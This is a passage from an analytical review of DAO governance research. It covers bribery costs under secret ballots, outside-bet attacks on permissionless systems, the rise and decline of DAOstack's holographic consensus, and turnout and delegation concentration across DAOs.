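*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the blocs from voting records, since nobody can observe what voters want. It tests the method on Uniswap, where a preliminary vote is supposed to build agreement before the binding one. The average score was 0.78 for preliminary votes and 0.66 for binding votes. A lower score means more agreement, so this fits the expected rise. However, unpopular proposals tend to drop out after the preliminary stage, so the binding votes would look more unanimous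 even if nobody had changed their mind.

The estimate also treats abstention as a sign that the voter has little at stake. But a rationally ignorant member may have $50 at stake and abstain because her vote is worth only 4 cents to her. The method would put her in the inactivity whale with people who don't care about the result, although a briber would have to pay her far more if her vote alone decided it.

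### How much secrecy raises the price

A secret ballot should make bribes harder to enforce. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, calculate how much more a briber has to pay. In their model, voters know their own preferences and have accurate expectations about everyone else's. The briber announces his payments, and each voter then does what is best for her. Let *U* be what she loses if the briber's side wins, *Δ* how much her vote changes its chance of winning, and *α* how much her vote changes her chance of being paid. She accepts a bribe *b* if

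b ≥ U × Δ / α

Suppose Ana would lose $50 if the briber's side won, and her vote has a 1-in-1,000 chance of deciding the result. If votes are public, the briber can pay her only if she complies, so *α* is 1 and she accepts 5 cents. If votes are secret but the published totals give him some evidence of how she voted, *α* might be 0.1, which raises the price to 50 cents. If the DAO announces only the winner, the best he can do is pay her when his side wins. Her vote then changes her chance of payment only when it decides the result, so *α* is 1/1,000 and he has to pay $50.

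Most DAOs want to publish more than the winner, but in token voting the totals can reveal how individuals voted. If one voter has 1.2 tokens and everyone else has exactly 1, she voted for the side whose total ends in .2. Breckenridge and colleagues applied more powerful versions of this reasoning to 3,844 past proposals from 31 DAOs, treating the ballots as if they had been secret. They could identify at least one person's vote on 81 per cent of the proposals and everyone's vote on 29 per cent.

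The proposed remedy is to announce the correct winner but add a small random error to the vote totals. In simulations on 3,582 proposals, the error was at most 10 per cent of the voting weight 95 per cent of the time. The cost of bribery rose by an average factor of 1.5 compared with public votes, and by a factor of 4.1 on proposals where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to change the result. Announcing only the winner would have raised it by a factor of 2.9 across all proposals and 14.2 on that subset. Secrecy achieves little where one voter holds a majority of the voting weight, because the result reveals how that voter voted.

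These factors come from simulated voters, whose preferences Breckenridge and colleagues had to infer from past votes. The factors also rest on the assumption that voters can't prove to a briber how they voted, but a Dark DAO is designed to let them do that. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 large DAOs in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* and found that only Illuvium even hides votes while voting is open. Illuvium publishes the votes afterwards, so a briber can still check them before paying.

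### Betting on the system's failure

Bribes are one kind of outside payoff. Someone can also profit by betting that a system will fail and then making it fail. Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, conclude that an open system can't safely depend on its participants being rational. Their argument has three premises:

1. Anyone can join under a pseudonym, perhaps for a modest fee.
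2. The system doesn't dominate the world economy, so outsiders can raise or borrow as much money as it is worth.
3. The system needs its assumption. Some behaviour that loses money inside the system would break it, or make it noticeably likelier to fail.

An outsider can therefore join, bet against the system in another market, and then act as no rational participant was expected to, taking a loss inside the system to win the bet.

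Suppose an act of sabotage costs an attacker $100,000 and would cut the price of the imaginary DAO's token from $2 to 50 cents. He borrows 150,000 tokens and sells them for $300,000. After the sabotage, he buys them back for $75,000 and returns them. The bet earns him $225,000, so he makes $125,000 overall before borrowing costs. If a failed attempt left the price unchanged, he would break even on average with a 44 per cent chance of success. Ford and Böhme apply the same reasoning to the common claim that large Bitcoin miners won't attack Bitcoin because they own so much of it. If a miner has bet heavily enough against the currency, he gains more from a fall in its price than he loses on his own coins.

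Anyone can join most DAOs that have tradable tokens, so the premise that the system is open usually holds. DAOstack's reputation system makes entry harder, but an existing member can still place the bet. Ford and Böhme accept that their argument doesn't cover closed groups whose members can sue one another, or national currencies whose users the police can find.

Outside money exists, but the attacker also needs someone to bet with. If he can borrow only 50,000 tokens, the bet earns $75,000 and the attack loses $25,000. A small DAO's token may have few lenders or none. Ford and Böhme reply that he could set up a market himself, and that markets for such bets grow as a system becomes more valuable. He still has to find people who trust the system enough to take the other side, without alerting them to the attack. Hacking Distributed points out that if traders could watch a vote-buying scheme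 gather support, the token's price would fall before the attack and remove the profit.

Some harmful behaviour must exist almost by definition, because if nothing participants did could break the system, there would be no need to assume that they were rational. But causing the harm may cost more than the bet can win. If the DAO could confiscate $1 million from the saboteur, the same sabotage would lose money. The argument proves that outside bets can defeat an incentive, but whether they do depends on how much the sabotage costs and how much the bet can win. Ford and Böhme call the argument a rough and informal sketch, and suggest that risk aversion and other costs explain why known attacks on large systems are rare.

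A designer could add outside bets to the model and still assume that agents are rational, but would then need to know how large those bets might become, and a DAO's software can't measure that.

Later work makes parts of the argument precise. Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues prove in a game-theoretic model that any rational operator of a blockchain's computers has an incentive to join an attack, and conclude that assuming rationality gives a false sense of security. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) estimates the price of one attack on Ethereum, in which the attacker pays operators to leave so that its own share grows. In a model where the briber moves first and the operators respond, it puts the best bribe at 9.23 ether per operator, or about $34,000.

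Other papers look for designs that avoid the problem. *The economic limits of permissionless consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden) studies when a system can make attacks very expensive without harming honest participants, for example by confiscating only the attacker's deposit. An attacker who owns tokens also loses money if the token's price collapses, but so do other holders, and anyone who bet on the collapse profits. Leshno (2024) constructs a system that anyone can help operate and that is economically secure without relying on payments to operators. Its security depends partly on its users' cooperation.

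### Delays, locks, identities and honest people

A DAO can also make attacks slower or riskier by requiring a delay before voting. The delay gives members time to notice a suspicious token purchase and organise against it, but it also gives a briber more time to find sellers. Pahari and colleagues found delays of one to seven days in 11 of their 48 DAOs and no delay in eight.

Locking voters' tokens for months after a vote stops people from borrowing tokens for a day, voting for a harmful proposal and returning the tokens before the price falls. It doesn't deter the buyer in the white paper, who has already accepted the loss of his tokens' value. It also doesn't make a small holder refuse a bribe, because if the proposal passes, her locked tokens lose value whether or not she took the bribe.

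Identity checks stop one person from posing as fifty and make it possible to punish an attacker. But Hacking Distributed argues that they don't prevent vote buying as long as people control the keys to their own accounts, because someone with a verified identity can still sell her vote. Many DAOs instead let a designated group veto decisions. This can stop a theft, but members have to trust the group, as TheDAO's members had to trust its curators.

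Some models don't assume that everyone is alike. The BAR model divides participants into *Byzantine* ones, who may do anything, *altruistic* ones, who follow the rules even against their own interest, and *rational* ones, who act in their own interest. A related standard, (*k*, *t*)-robustness, requires that no group of up to *k* people can gain by breaking the rules together, even if up to *t* others behave arbitrarily, and that those *t* can't harm the rest. Ford and Böhme note that such guarantees sometimes seem achievable in closed systems with strong identities. They argue that security in an open system generally requires some participants who are honest even when it isn't in their interest. People may need a reward to join but then mostly behave honestly.

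The P + epsilon attack fails if 51 of the 101 voters always tell the truth, and the attacker then owes $550 if the other 50 accept his offer. If only 40 are honest and ten are malicious enough to vote "delivered" without a bribe, he needs 41 of the remaining 51. An attacker who doesn't know these numbers can't assume the bribe will cost him nothing.

Buterin suggests that this uncertainty may help explain why Bitcoin has survived. In theory, an attacker could offer to pay miners slightly more than their usual reward for supporting a fraudulent version of the ledger, but only if that version lost. Perhaps enough miners are altruistic to make attackers doubt that this would work. But miners may also distrust the offer, and attackers may dislike the risk, so Bitcoin's survival is weak evidence of how many miners would refuse the money.

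## What the records of DAOstack show, 2019 to 2023

For four years, DAOs on the DAOstack platform used holographic consensus to decide how to spend money, and anyone can read their proposals, votes and bets on the blockchain. DAOstack expected the bets to pick out the proposals that members wanted, and the records partly support this. It also expected an open network of outsiders to place the bets for profit, which the records contradict.

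### From token sale to abandonment

DAOstack started in late 2016 with money from two Israeli investors and a venture capital fund. Its $30 million token sale sold out in 66 seconds. Davó and colleagues date the sale to April 2018, but in an announcement published by Unlock Blockchain, DAOstack scheduled the main sale for 8 May and offered 40 million of the 60 million GEN tokens. It said most of the proceeds would go into a fund, and GEN holders would propose how to spend it.

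The platform's first DAO, Genesis Alpha, gave users a say in running DAOstack. Genesis DAO's *Important updates & GenDAO calendar* (2019) reports a hack on 8 February 2019, two months before the platform's application launched on Ethereum's main network. The records researchers use begin with that launch in April. Genesis Alpha grew to 268 members but broke up in early 2020 because participants and the DAOstack team wanted different things. They disagreed about accountability, how well the DAO managed its funds, and whether its members shared more than self-interest. Pick and Beecroft, who took part from early on, discuss this as a case of dissensus, in which people must negotiate incompatible differences. Some activity continued after the break-up. Davó and colleagues count 18 separate months with proposals, so the last proposal can't have come before September 2020.

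In June 2019, the cryptocurrency project Kyber Network began a 60-day trial with about 5,000 members. Software had enrolled them automatically with a preset amount of reputation. Only about 1 per cent of them ever voted, and 27 per cent of the 56 proposals passed. According to KyberSwap's *KyberDAO*, Kyber later ran a DAO that pays token holders part of its trading fees for voting.

The platform's most active DAO was DXdao, created to govern a decentralised exchange. It had 2,356 proposals, about 62 per cent of the total across the platform's active DAOs. The second most active was dOrg, a cooperative of software developers, with 488.

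In early 2020, DAOstack expanded to xDai, a cheaper blockchain linked to Ethereum. It promoted the move at a conference in Denver, where a DAO called BuffiDAO gained 2,700 members and let them vote for the best presentations. More than 30 DAOs started on xDai afterwards, but most of their members soon left.

The number of active DAOs began falling in May 2020. DAOstack's developers stopped supporting the software in early 2021, and by the middle of that year only DXdao and necDAO, the DAO of a cryptocurrency exchange, were active. The website went offline in November 2022. DXdao put up its own copy, but in April 2023 its members voted to stop using DAOstack. dOrg had already moved elsewhere and outlived the platform. *The Tyranny of Structurelessness Is Killing DAOs, Says dOrg's Magenta Ceiba* (terezabizkova, 2026) reports a dOrg project manager's views on why most DAOs collapse.

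### Two studies of the same platform

*A Scalable Voting System* (Faqir-Rhazoui, Arroyo Gallardo and Hassan Collado, 2021) covers 22 DAOs with about 6,000 users from April 2019 to June 2020. The records contained 1,085 proposals, 4,617 votes and 2,017 stakes, according to a summary by P2P Models. That is an average of about four votes and two stakes per proposal.

Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues treated a boost as a forecast that a proposal would pass, and the lack of one as a forecast that it would fail. They compared these forecasts with the results in DAOs with up to 23 members and in larger ones. In both groups, members approved most boosted proposals. The lack of a boost predicted failure less reliably, especially in small DAOs. They concluded that holographic consensus seemed to work as intended in large DAOs.

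Davó and colleagues studied all 92 DAOs on the platform over its whole life. They excluded DAOs with no proposals or fewer than three voters, which they considered casual tests, and combined several versions of dOrg and DXdao, leaving 23 organisations. They also interviewed six users. Arroyo and Hassan worked on both this study and the earlier one, and its data include the period the earlier study covered, so the two are not independent.

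These are some of the DAOs in the later study, with DXdao's activity on each blockchain shown separately:

| DAO | Members | Ever voted | Proposals | Approved | Boost matched result | Members needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXdao on Ethereum | 489 | 27% | 918 | 86% | 99% | 16 |
| DXdao on xDai | 402 | 23% | 1,438 | 93% | 97% | 14 |
| Genesis Alpha | 268 | 48% | 387 | 70% | 97% | 62 |
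| dOrg, first version | 25 | 76% | 317 | 85% | 22% | 3 |
| necDAO | 140 | 28% | 43 | 65% | 88% | 5 |
| Kyber trial | 4,946 | 1% | 56 | 27% | 96% | 711 |

The last column gives the smallest number of members who together held more than half the reputation. The column before it counts a match when a boosted proposal passed or an unboosted one failed. Davó and colleagues call this "precision", which normally refers only to boosted proposals, but the numbers fit overall accuracy. For example, one tiny DAO approved all four of its proposals and scored zero, which would be its accuracy if none of them had been boosted.

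### How well boosts predicted approval

Davó and colleagues found that, among proposals that closed before June 2021, 97 per cent of the boosted ones passed. Boosted proposals made up 76 per cent of those that members approved, but 48 per cent of unboosted proposals also passed.

The 97 per cent has to be compared with how often proposals passed in general. For every 1,000 proposals, the three percentages imply roughly the following:

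| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted | 592 | 18 | 610 |
| Not boosted | 187 | 203 | 390 |
| All | 779 | 221 | 1,000 |

About 22 per cent of all proposals failed, so someone who predicted that every proposal would pass would have been right 77.9 per cent of the time. Predictors did better on the proposals they boosted, of which only 3 per cent failed. But if the lack of a boost counts as a forecast of failure, the system was right 79.5 per cent of the time, barely more often than someone who predicted that everything would pass.

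That second comparison is a little unfair to the predictors, because a proposal may go unboosted when it doesn't need a boost to pass. This was common at dOrg, where three members held more than half the reputation and could pass a proposal by absolute majority. At least 280 of dOrg's roughly 430 approved proposals passed without a boost. dOrg made about an eighth of the platform's proposals but accounted for about two thirds of the mismatches between boosts and results.

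In a large DAO, by contrast, unboosted proposals fail almost automatically. Kyber's members needed at least 711 voters to reach an absolute majority, and only about 50 people ever voted. All of the roughly 15 proposals that passed must therefore have been boosted, and every unboosted proposal had to fail whatever its merits. The high scores of large DAOs partly reflect how hard it was to pass a proposal without a boost. This would also explain why Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues found that a missing boost meant less in small DAOs.

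A fairer test would apply the same rule to boosted and unboosted proposals. Davó and colleagues report that 80 per cent of the unboosted proposals that failed had lost by a relative majority, and the other 20 per cent lacked enough support to meet the stricter requirement for unboosted proposals. If that 20 per cent had been decided by relative majority and nobody had voted differently, 58 per cent of all unboosted proposals would have passed. This is still far below the 97 per cent for boosted proposals, so boosts did carry information about what voters would approve.

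The stakes may not have carried much information that voters hadn't already revealed. Stakers could see any votes already cast when they bet, and members who staked on a proposal could also vote for it. The comparison between boosted and unboosted proposals also mixes DAOs with different habits, since many of the unboosted proposals came from dOrg.

Boosted proposals were even more likely to pass than in the earlier study, but unboosted ones no longer reliably failed. Davó and colleagues suggest that the voting system worked less well as the community declined. A change in the mix of DAOs could have the same effect. If a larger share of proposals came from groups like dOrg, which could easily pass proposals without boosts, overall accuracy would fall even if predictors were as good as before.

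### Decisions by a handful of members

Davó and colleagues found that around 65 per cent of members never voted on anything. That share would be over 90 per cent if it included everyone whom Kyber and BuffiDAO enrolled. They also found that an average proposal drew votes from 8 per cent of a DAO's members. Average turnout was 0.8 per cent of DXdao's 575 members, or four to five people, and 11 per cent of dOrg's 34 members, or about four people. Fewer than 1 per cent of proposals attracted more than 20 votes.

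According to DXdao's guide, the system is meant to spare a DAO from occupying its whole population with a single decision. Holographic consensus worked in the sense that it used little attention. DXdao handled up to 60 new proposals in 15 days, and Genesis Alpha up to 40, which would have been difficult if each one had needed an absolute majority.

Davó and colleagues also treat high approval rates as a sign of success, but a DAO that approved every request, including the wasteful ones, would have the highest rate. Most boosted votes were unopposed, which could mean that the absent members agreed or that they hadn't looked. Neither study's data could distinguish between these explanations, so neither study could test whether a few voters represented the rest.

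Proposals that attracted more votes also attracted more disagreement. We would expect this if members skipped routine proposals and voted on controversial ones, as the design requires. It could equally be that proposals with more voters were more likely to include a dissenter.

The records also bear on the danger that a minority might use a boost to take a DAO's money. necDAO started with 17,000 ether, then worth $2.8 million, and most of its members never voted, but Davó and colleagues describe no theft of this kind. One reason may be that reputation was concentrated, which made these DAOs less democratic but perhaps easier to protect. Five necDAO members held more than half of its reputation, so a small group of attackers would have needed all the largest holders to be inattentive for a week.

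DAOstack had made reputation non-transferable to prevent such concentration. Concentration still tended to be greater in large DAOs, although Genesis Alpha was an exception, since it took 62 members to form a majority there. Davó and colleagues compare this tendency to the "iron law of oligarchy", the idea that organisations which start out democratic gradually come under the control of a few people.

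### Who placed the bets

DAO members supporting their own DAO's proposals placed 83 per cent of all stakes. Nearly a third of proposals received a stake from the person who had submitted them, and 66 per cent received a stake from at least one member.

Davó and colleagues interpret that 34 per cent as the work of independent predictors. But proposals on which nobody staked also have no stake from a member. Unless they excluded those proposals, the true share that relied on outsiders was lower. If the 83 per cent is a share of the number of stakes, it may also differ from the members' share of the money staked.

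The open network of predictors that DAOstack had planned hardly existed. Only 1 per cent of addresses belonged to more than one DAO, or 8 per cent if Kyber and BuffiDAO are excluded, so few people are likely to have followed many DAOs in search of profitable bets. Davó and colleagues conclude that the economic incentive was too weak to make outsiders follow and bet on proposals. They argue that holographic consensus loses its purpose without independent predictors, because staking becomes a way for wealthier members to speed up their own proposals.

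This outcome can occur even if everyone acts rationally. Like Farah, a proposer can gain by staking on her own grant even when an outsider would lose. The proposers' stakes are the best evidence that payoffs beyond the staking rewards mattered, because the blockchain records both the stake and the grant request.

The other members' stakes are harder to interpret, because the records would look the same whatever the motive. These members may have wanted a colleague's project to succeed, or expected a favour in return. They may also have staked purely for the intended payoff, since predicting the outcome is easiest for members. Someone who has already read a proposal in order to vote on it needs no further reading before betting, and she knows her colleagues' opinions better than a stranger does.

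The whole market was small for outsiders. In the 15 months of the earlier study, the platform had about 72 proposals a month. If each had DAOstack's sample downstake of 250 GEN and 78 per cent passed, the DAOs would have paid successful predictors about 14,000 GEN a month. At GEN's highest market price of 66 cents, that is about $9,300, enough to support one or two professional predictors if they had no competition. At the last known price of just under 3 cents, it is about $400, less than the $720 cost of spending half an hour on each proposal at $20 an hour.

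Outsiders also had to share these winnings with members who staked for other reasons. Suppose a proposer has staked 251 GEN to boost her own proposal, which has a 90 per cent chance of passing. An outsider who then adds the most profitable stake, about 500 GEN, expects to gain 100 GEN before costs, compared with 200 if he had been the only supporter. Self-interested members can therefore drive out the independent predictors whose judgment the DAO wanted to buy.

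The members who staked appear to have chosen sensibly. With a 97 per cent success rate, a typical bet makes money before costs if the stakes in favour are less than about 32 times the stakes against. This assumes that large and small bets succeeded equally often and that the DAOs had enough GEN to pay the winners.

People may also have overlooked an easy profit. A staker can collect the downstake even if the proposal is never boosted. If dOrg used the sample settings and had enough GEN, a lone supporter could have staked 1 GEN on each of the 280 or more proposals that passed without a boost and collected about 70,000 GEN, worth $46,000 at the highest price. If nobody did, that would suggest potential predictors didn't understand the reward or weren't looking for it, though they might also have known that dOrg offered a smaller reward or couldn't pay.

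The stake records contain the date, amount and address of every bet, so a researcher could calculate what each staker earned and how much money went uncollected. These figures would distinguish between the explanations better than the share of stakes that came from members. If bets on other people's proposals were rarely worth the time and fees, outsiders were right to stay away. If such bets were reliably profitable for months and few people placed them, at least some potential predictors failed to optimise or had never heard of DAOstack.

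### What six users told the researchers

Davó and colleagues interviewed six users for about an hour each between September and November 2021. They recruited the users through a message on the chat service Discord and through referrals. All six had been members of Genesis Alpha and at least one other DAO on the platform.

The users called holographic consensus "cool", "elegant" or "innovative", and thought it useful for filtering out poor proposals. But they found it too complex or underdeveloped to work well on a large scale. They complained about the cost and said boosting sometimes malfunctioned. Two had stopped voting because it was too expensive, and two others because they no longer had enough reputation after a period of inactivity.

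Much of the decision-making took place before the vote. Members discussed draft proposals on chat services and forums, mainly to make sure the proposals would pass. One user said that people who wanted more power would "ping users in private" to get votes. Another said he had to ask members to vote for a proposal to increase his own reputation, which he sometimes found painful.

This lobbying helps to explain why boosted proposals nearly always passed. If a proposer has already secured the necessary votes, she can stake on her proposal with little risk because it will almost certainly pass. The lobbying also means that voters weren't acting independently, although it may have improved some proposals as well as spreading favours.

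Three of the six users said that joining some of the DAOs, especially the biggest, required money to invest in tokens. One called it "a rich men's game". Others thought hierarchy was natural and compared a DAO to a company or a club. Nobody could buy reputation directly, but members still had to buy GEN to boost a proposal and pay a fee each time they voted. The users also didn't always distinguish reputation from tokens that people could buy.

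Interviews with six people can show that these problems occurred, but not how common they were. In the study's published reviews (PeerJ, *Review History*, 2025), one reviewer doubted that so few interviews could cover the range of users' experiences, and another noted that all six interviewees were already active members. Davó and colleagues acknowledge the bias toward active members and add that the interviews took place after the platform's decline, which may have affected what the interviewees remembered.

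The selection of users matters most for the question of why predictors were missing. All six users belonged to the DAOs, so none could explain from experience why outsiders stayed away. To find out, researchers would have to ask people who held GEN or bet in other prediction markets but never staked on DAOstack.

### Why the platform declined

Fees may well have reduced activity on DAOstack's Ethereum DAOs. Ethereum's fees rose sharply in the second half of 2020, activity on these DAOs fell, and two of the six interviewed users said that cost had stopped them from voting. Fees are a particular problem for holographic consensus because users pay them to stake and to claim their winnings as well as to vote.

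The number of active DAOs on DAOstack stopped growing in July 2019, at about ten, and began to fall in May 2020. *Effect of the Gas Price Surges on User Activity in the DAOs* (Faqir-Rhazoui, Ariza-Garzón and colleagues) examined 191 DAOs on DAOstack and a rival platform, DAOhaus. It used a statistical model that relates each day's transaction fees and activity to those of previous days, and found that fees had only a minor influence on activity. Such a model is good at detecting users who wait a few days for lower fees, but it could miss a DAO that leaves permanently because of them.

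The move to xDai offers another test, because it made transactions cheaper while keeping the same voting system. Only DXdao had lasting activity there. The published figures for the other seven active DAOs on xDai are consistent with nobody ever having boosted a proposal. Lower fees were not enough to create a community of voters and predictors. DXdao, which already had a community, made about 50 proposals a month on xDai in the months when it made any, compared with 20 on Ethereum. Cheaper transactions may have helped people who already had a reason to use the system, but the difference could also be due to DXdao moving its routine business to xDai.

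Most DAOs on the platform were also too small to need holographic consensus. Half of the 92 had three members or fewer, and only 15 had more than 20. Three people can usually reach an absolute majority by talking to one another. Davó and colleagues found that only four DAOs ever received more than 30 proposals within 15 days. The rest had too few proposals to need predictors and boosting, and the additional rules made every decision harder to understand.

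Competitors offered simpler tools. Snapshot, which collects votes without fees, eventually hosted more than 68,000 DAOs, and dOrg was among those that left DAOstack for other platforms. But Snapshot can't fully explain why DAOstack fell behind, because DAOstack already trailed platforms that charged fees. In April 2020, it had 12 active DAOs, while Aragon, which started at about the same time, had 158.

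Many DAOs on every platform become inactive. Fewer than 5 per cent of the DAOs on Aragon and DAOhaus were active in the year to June 2024, and Davó and colleagues compare the inactive ones to the many wikis and open-source projects that people start and abandon. Some DAOs had only a temporary purpose, such as organising an event. DAOstack needed a steady supply of new DAOs to replace those that left, but none joined after 2020.

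These explanations reinforce one another. DAOstack had few large DAOs, so there were few proposals worth predicting, and without many predictors, members had to find and stake on proposals themselves. The end of DAOstack is weak evidence about holographic consensus, because the platform might have failed even with ordinary voting, and holographic consensus might have attracted more predictors on a more popular platform. The low share of outside stakes is better evidence against the incentive, at least at the scale DAOstack reached.

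### The case for paying outsiders more

Davó and colleagues argue that the design could still be valuable to DAOs that struggle to direct attention to important proposals, if the ecosystem is large enough to support an independent market of predictors. They recommend paying outside stakers more, for example by refunding their fees or giving them newly created tokens. They also suggest that DAOs start with simple voting and add more complex rules only once they have enough members or proposals.

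Predictors would have lost few proposals to bet on if DAOs had used boosting only where it was needed. The four DAOs with the highest peaks (DXdao, Genesis Alpha, dOrg and Kyber) made about 86 per cent of the proposals on the platform's active DAOs. Removing voting fees would also help predictors, because their bets are safer when members can afford to vote.

Whether higher pay would work depends on why outsiders stayed away. A $6 refund would substantially improve a bet with an expected profit of $9, but it would do less to attract people who found the system confusing or had never heard of it. Davó and colleagues cite research on Wikipedia suggesting that people contribute to such communities mainly for reasons other than external rewards. They add that it may have been too optimistic to expect outsiders to take more interest in a DAO than its own members did.

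Paying outsiders more than members also creates a new problem. The contract identifies predictors only by address, and a member can open a second address that holds no reputation. If she bets on her own grant from that address, she collects the outsider's bonus and her stake looks independent. A DAO could require predictors to prove who they are, but that would make joining harder for the strangers it is trying to attract. Without such a check, the share of stakes from apparent outsiders could rise from 17 to 80 per cent even if nobody new placed a bet.

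## Records of turnout, delegation and voting power across DAOs

On DAOstack, a small platform, about 8 per cent of a DAO's members voted on an average proposal. Larger datasets cover hundreds of other DAOs, most of which use tradable tokens and ordinary majority votes. If members weigh costs against benefits as Downs supposed, few should vote, large holders should vote more than small ones, and hardly anyone should pay a fee to cast a handful of votes. The records fit the first two predictions but not the third.

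### What voting costs and who pays

Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, collected every token transfer, delegation, proposal and vote in 21 DAOs on Ethereum up to 31 January 2023. They left out tokens held by smart contracts and exchanges, which usually can't vote. Five of the DAOs show how much they differ:

| DAO | Token holders | Delegates needed for a majority | Delegated votes used | Fees for votes, delegations and proposals | Total cost of governance | Pointless votes and delegations |
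|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | 368,193 | 11 | 21% | $234,000 | $3.2 million | 8% |
| Compound | 208,049 | 6 | 32% | $148,000 | $1.2 million | 10% |
| ENS | 64,290 | 19 | 39% | $6.5 million | $7.7 million | 2% |
| Gitcoin | 31,595 | 10 | 29% | $198,000 | $316,000 | 9% |
| Strike | 9,931 | 1 | 62% | $5,000 | $30,000 | 2% |

The row for ENS, which gives Ethereum accounts readable names, is the least certain because Feichtinger and colleagues also give its fees as about $3.5 million. Strike, a lending service, has the highest turnout of the five because one account casts nearly all the votes. That account holds 131,000 tokens, enough to meet the quorum of 130,000 alone.

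Governance also makes token transfers more expensive, which few holders would notice. Each transfer can change how many votes two delegates have, and the person making it pays for the extra computation. At Uniswap this came to almost $3 million, more than twelve times the fees for governance itself. Including those fees, each of the 39 votes Uniswap had held by then cost about $81,000. People who only traded the token paid most of the total.

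The fee for a single vote is usually modest. Messias, Pahari and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Blockchain Governance* that voters on Compound, a lending service, paid an average of $7.88, a median of $1.48 and a maximum of $294. The fee doesn't depend on the number of tokens voted, so people voting with fewer tokens pay more per token. The median cost per token was $6.69, and the average was $359 because some voters had only a tiny fraction of a token.

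Large holders vote more. Feichtinger and colleagues found that the share of voting power used was typically higher than the share of holders or delegates who voted. In the ten DAOs studied in *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), members with more tokens also voted more actively. Rational choice theory predicts this, but the size of the stake may not be the reason. Large holders are often founders or investors, who may follow the DAO's business as part of their job.

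### Small holders who vote at a loss

Some voters paid far more than their votes could have been worth to them. At Uniswap, according to Feichtinger and colleagues, 88 per cent of votes carried fewer than ten tokens and 47 per cent carried less than one, although a proposal needs 40 million to pass. Uniswap has issued a billion tokens, so if a proposal reduced their total value by $100 million, someone with one token would lose 10 cents. That person shouldn't pay more than that to vote against it, even if their vote were certain to decide the result.

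These voters may have motives other than a stake in the outcome, which can't explain their votes. Some may enjoy taking part. Others may hope for an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens that projects often make to accounts with a history of activity. A voter who sees a 1-in-100 chance that her voting record will earn her a $1,000 airdrop expects to gain $10, which is more than the average Compound fee, and she has no reason to read the proposal.

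Over three days in late 2022, many newly created accounts with tiny balances and similar transaction patterns delegated their voting power in Uniswap. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute most of these delegations to one or more airdrop hunters, but they inferred the motive from the pattern. Nobody has established how many of Uniswap's tiny votes have the same origin.

Other votes look like mistakes. In these DAOs, tokens carry no voting power until their holder delegates them, so holders who want to vote directly must first delegate to themselves. Feichtinger and colleagues call a vote pointless if the account has no voting power, and a delegation pointless if it names the holder's existing delegate. On an average day, almost 30 per cent of votes at ENS were pointless, and the proportion rose over time. (The figure in the table is much lower because most of ENS's governance transactions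 were delegations made just after its launch.) The researchers suspect that many users don't know they have to delegate to themselves.

An airdrop hunter might deliberately cast a worthless vote if she expects projects to check only whether an account has voted. But many people who cast worthless votes probably paid a fee for nothing, so these votes are the clearest sign in the records that people fail to optimise.

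Sharma and colleagues interviewed DAO participants, mostly founders and leaders, individually and in two groups. The participants gave three reasons why members often vote alike: the influence of whales, trust in well-known members, and peer pressure. Because votes are public, giving in to pressure can be as rational as copying a well-informed member, but neither produces independent votes. Founders and leaders are poorly placed to explain why most token holders don't vote.

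### Turnout when voting is free

Free votes often attract few voters, which suggests that fees are not the main obstacle to turnout. Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, examined free votes on Snapshot in 570 DAOs from July 2020 to September 2024. The average number of voters was 363, but the median was 28, and the three largest voters cast 68 per cent of the votes on average. On Compound, where voters pay fees, Messias and colleagues found that it took an average of 2.84 voters to supply half the votes.

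Free voting therefore doesn't guarantee either high turnout or broad influence. This fits rational ignorance, because removing a $1.48 fee still leaves voters with reading that takes $20 worth of their time. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fees, since the DAOs on Snapshot differ from Compound in many other ways. Free voting also has risks. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) mention in *Slaying the Dragon* that a DAO may hold parallel votes on several platforms or depend on a database that someone could alter.

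Some turnout figures are low partly because they count tokens that nobody could have voted with. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 large DAOs in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. They separated the tokens in public hands from those held in the DAO's treasury or promised to employees and investors for later release. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 required holders to register before voting, usually by delegating. On average, holders had registered 21 per cent of the tokens in public hands.

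Suppose a DAO has 1,000,000 tokens, of which 600,000 are in public hands and 126,000 are registered. If 43,000 tokens vote, turnout is 4.3 per cent of all tokens, 7 per cent of those in public hands, or 34 per cent of those registered. Studies use all three kinds of measure, so differences between their turnout figures may come from the choice of denominator rather than from voters' behaviour.

Many unregistered tokens sit in exchange accounts or lending services. Exchanges held over 10 per cent of the public tokens on average, and in 14 DAOs the tokens in exchanges and lending services outnumbered the registered ones. Their owners have usually given up their votes for convenience or to earn interest, which is reasonable if a vote is worth 4 cents, but they may never have considered voting. The exchange Binance registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, but it withdrew after a public outcry and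 called the registration a mistake.

ENS's token distribution suggests that inertia also affects participation. When ENS distributed its tokens in November 2021, recipients had to choose a delegate to claim them. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, an average of about 60 per cent of ENS holders took part in votes, directly or through a delegate, which is unusually high. The requirement made holders choose when they were already paying for a transaction, but it didn't make their votes more valuable. Holders elsewhere may therefore have never got round to delegating, rather than decided against it. Still, people collecting free tokens may choose a delegate carelessly, and many of the delegates chosen at ENS never voted.

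### How few delegates hold the votes

Researchers measure concentration in several ways, which can rank the same DAOs differently. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, if everyone has the same number of votes, to 1, if one account has them all. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of accounts that together hold a majority. Votes are spread more equally among Strike's delegates, with a Gini coefficient of 0.67, than among ENS's, with 0.94. But Strike has only four delegates, one of whom holds a majority, while a majority at ENS takes 19. The Nakamoto coefficient is more useful for judging who can decide a vote. It was below 10 in 17 of the 21 DAOs.

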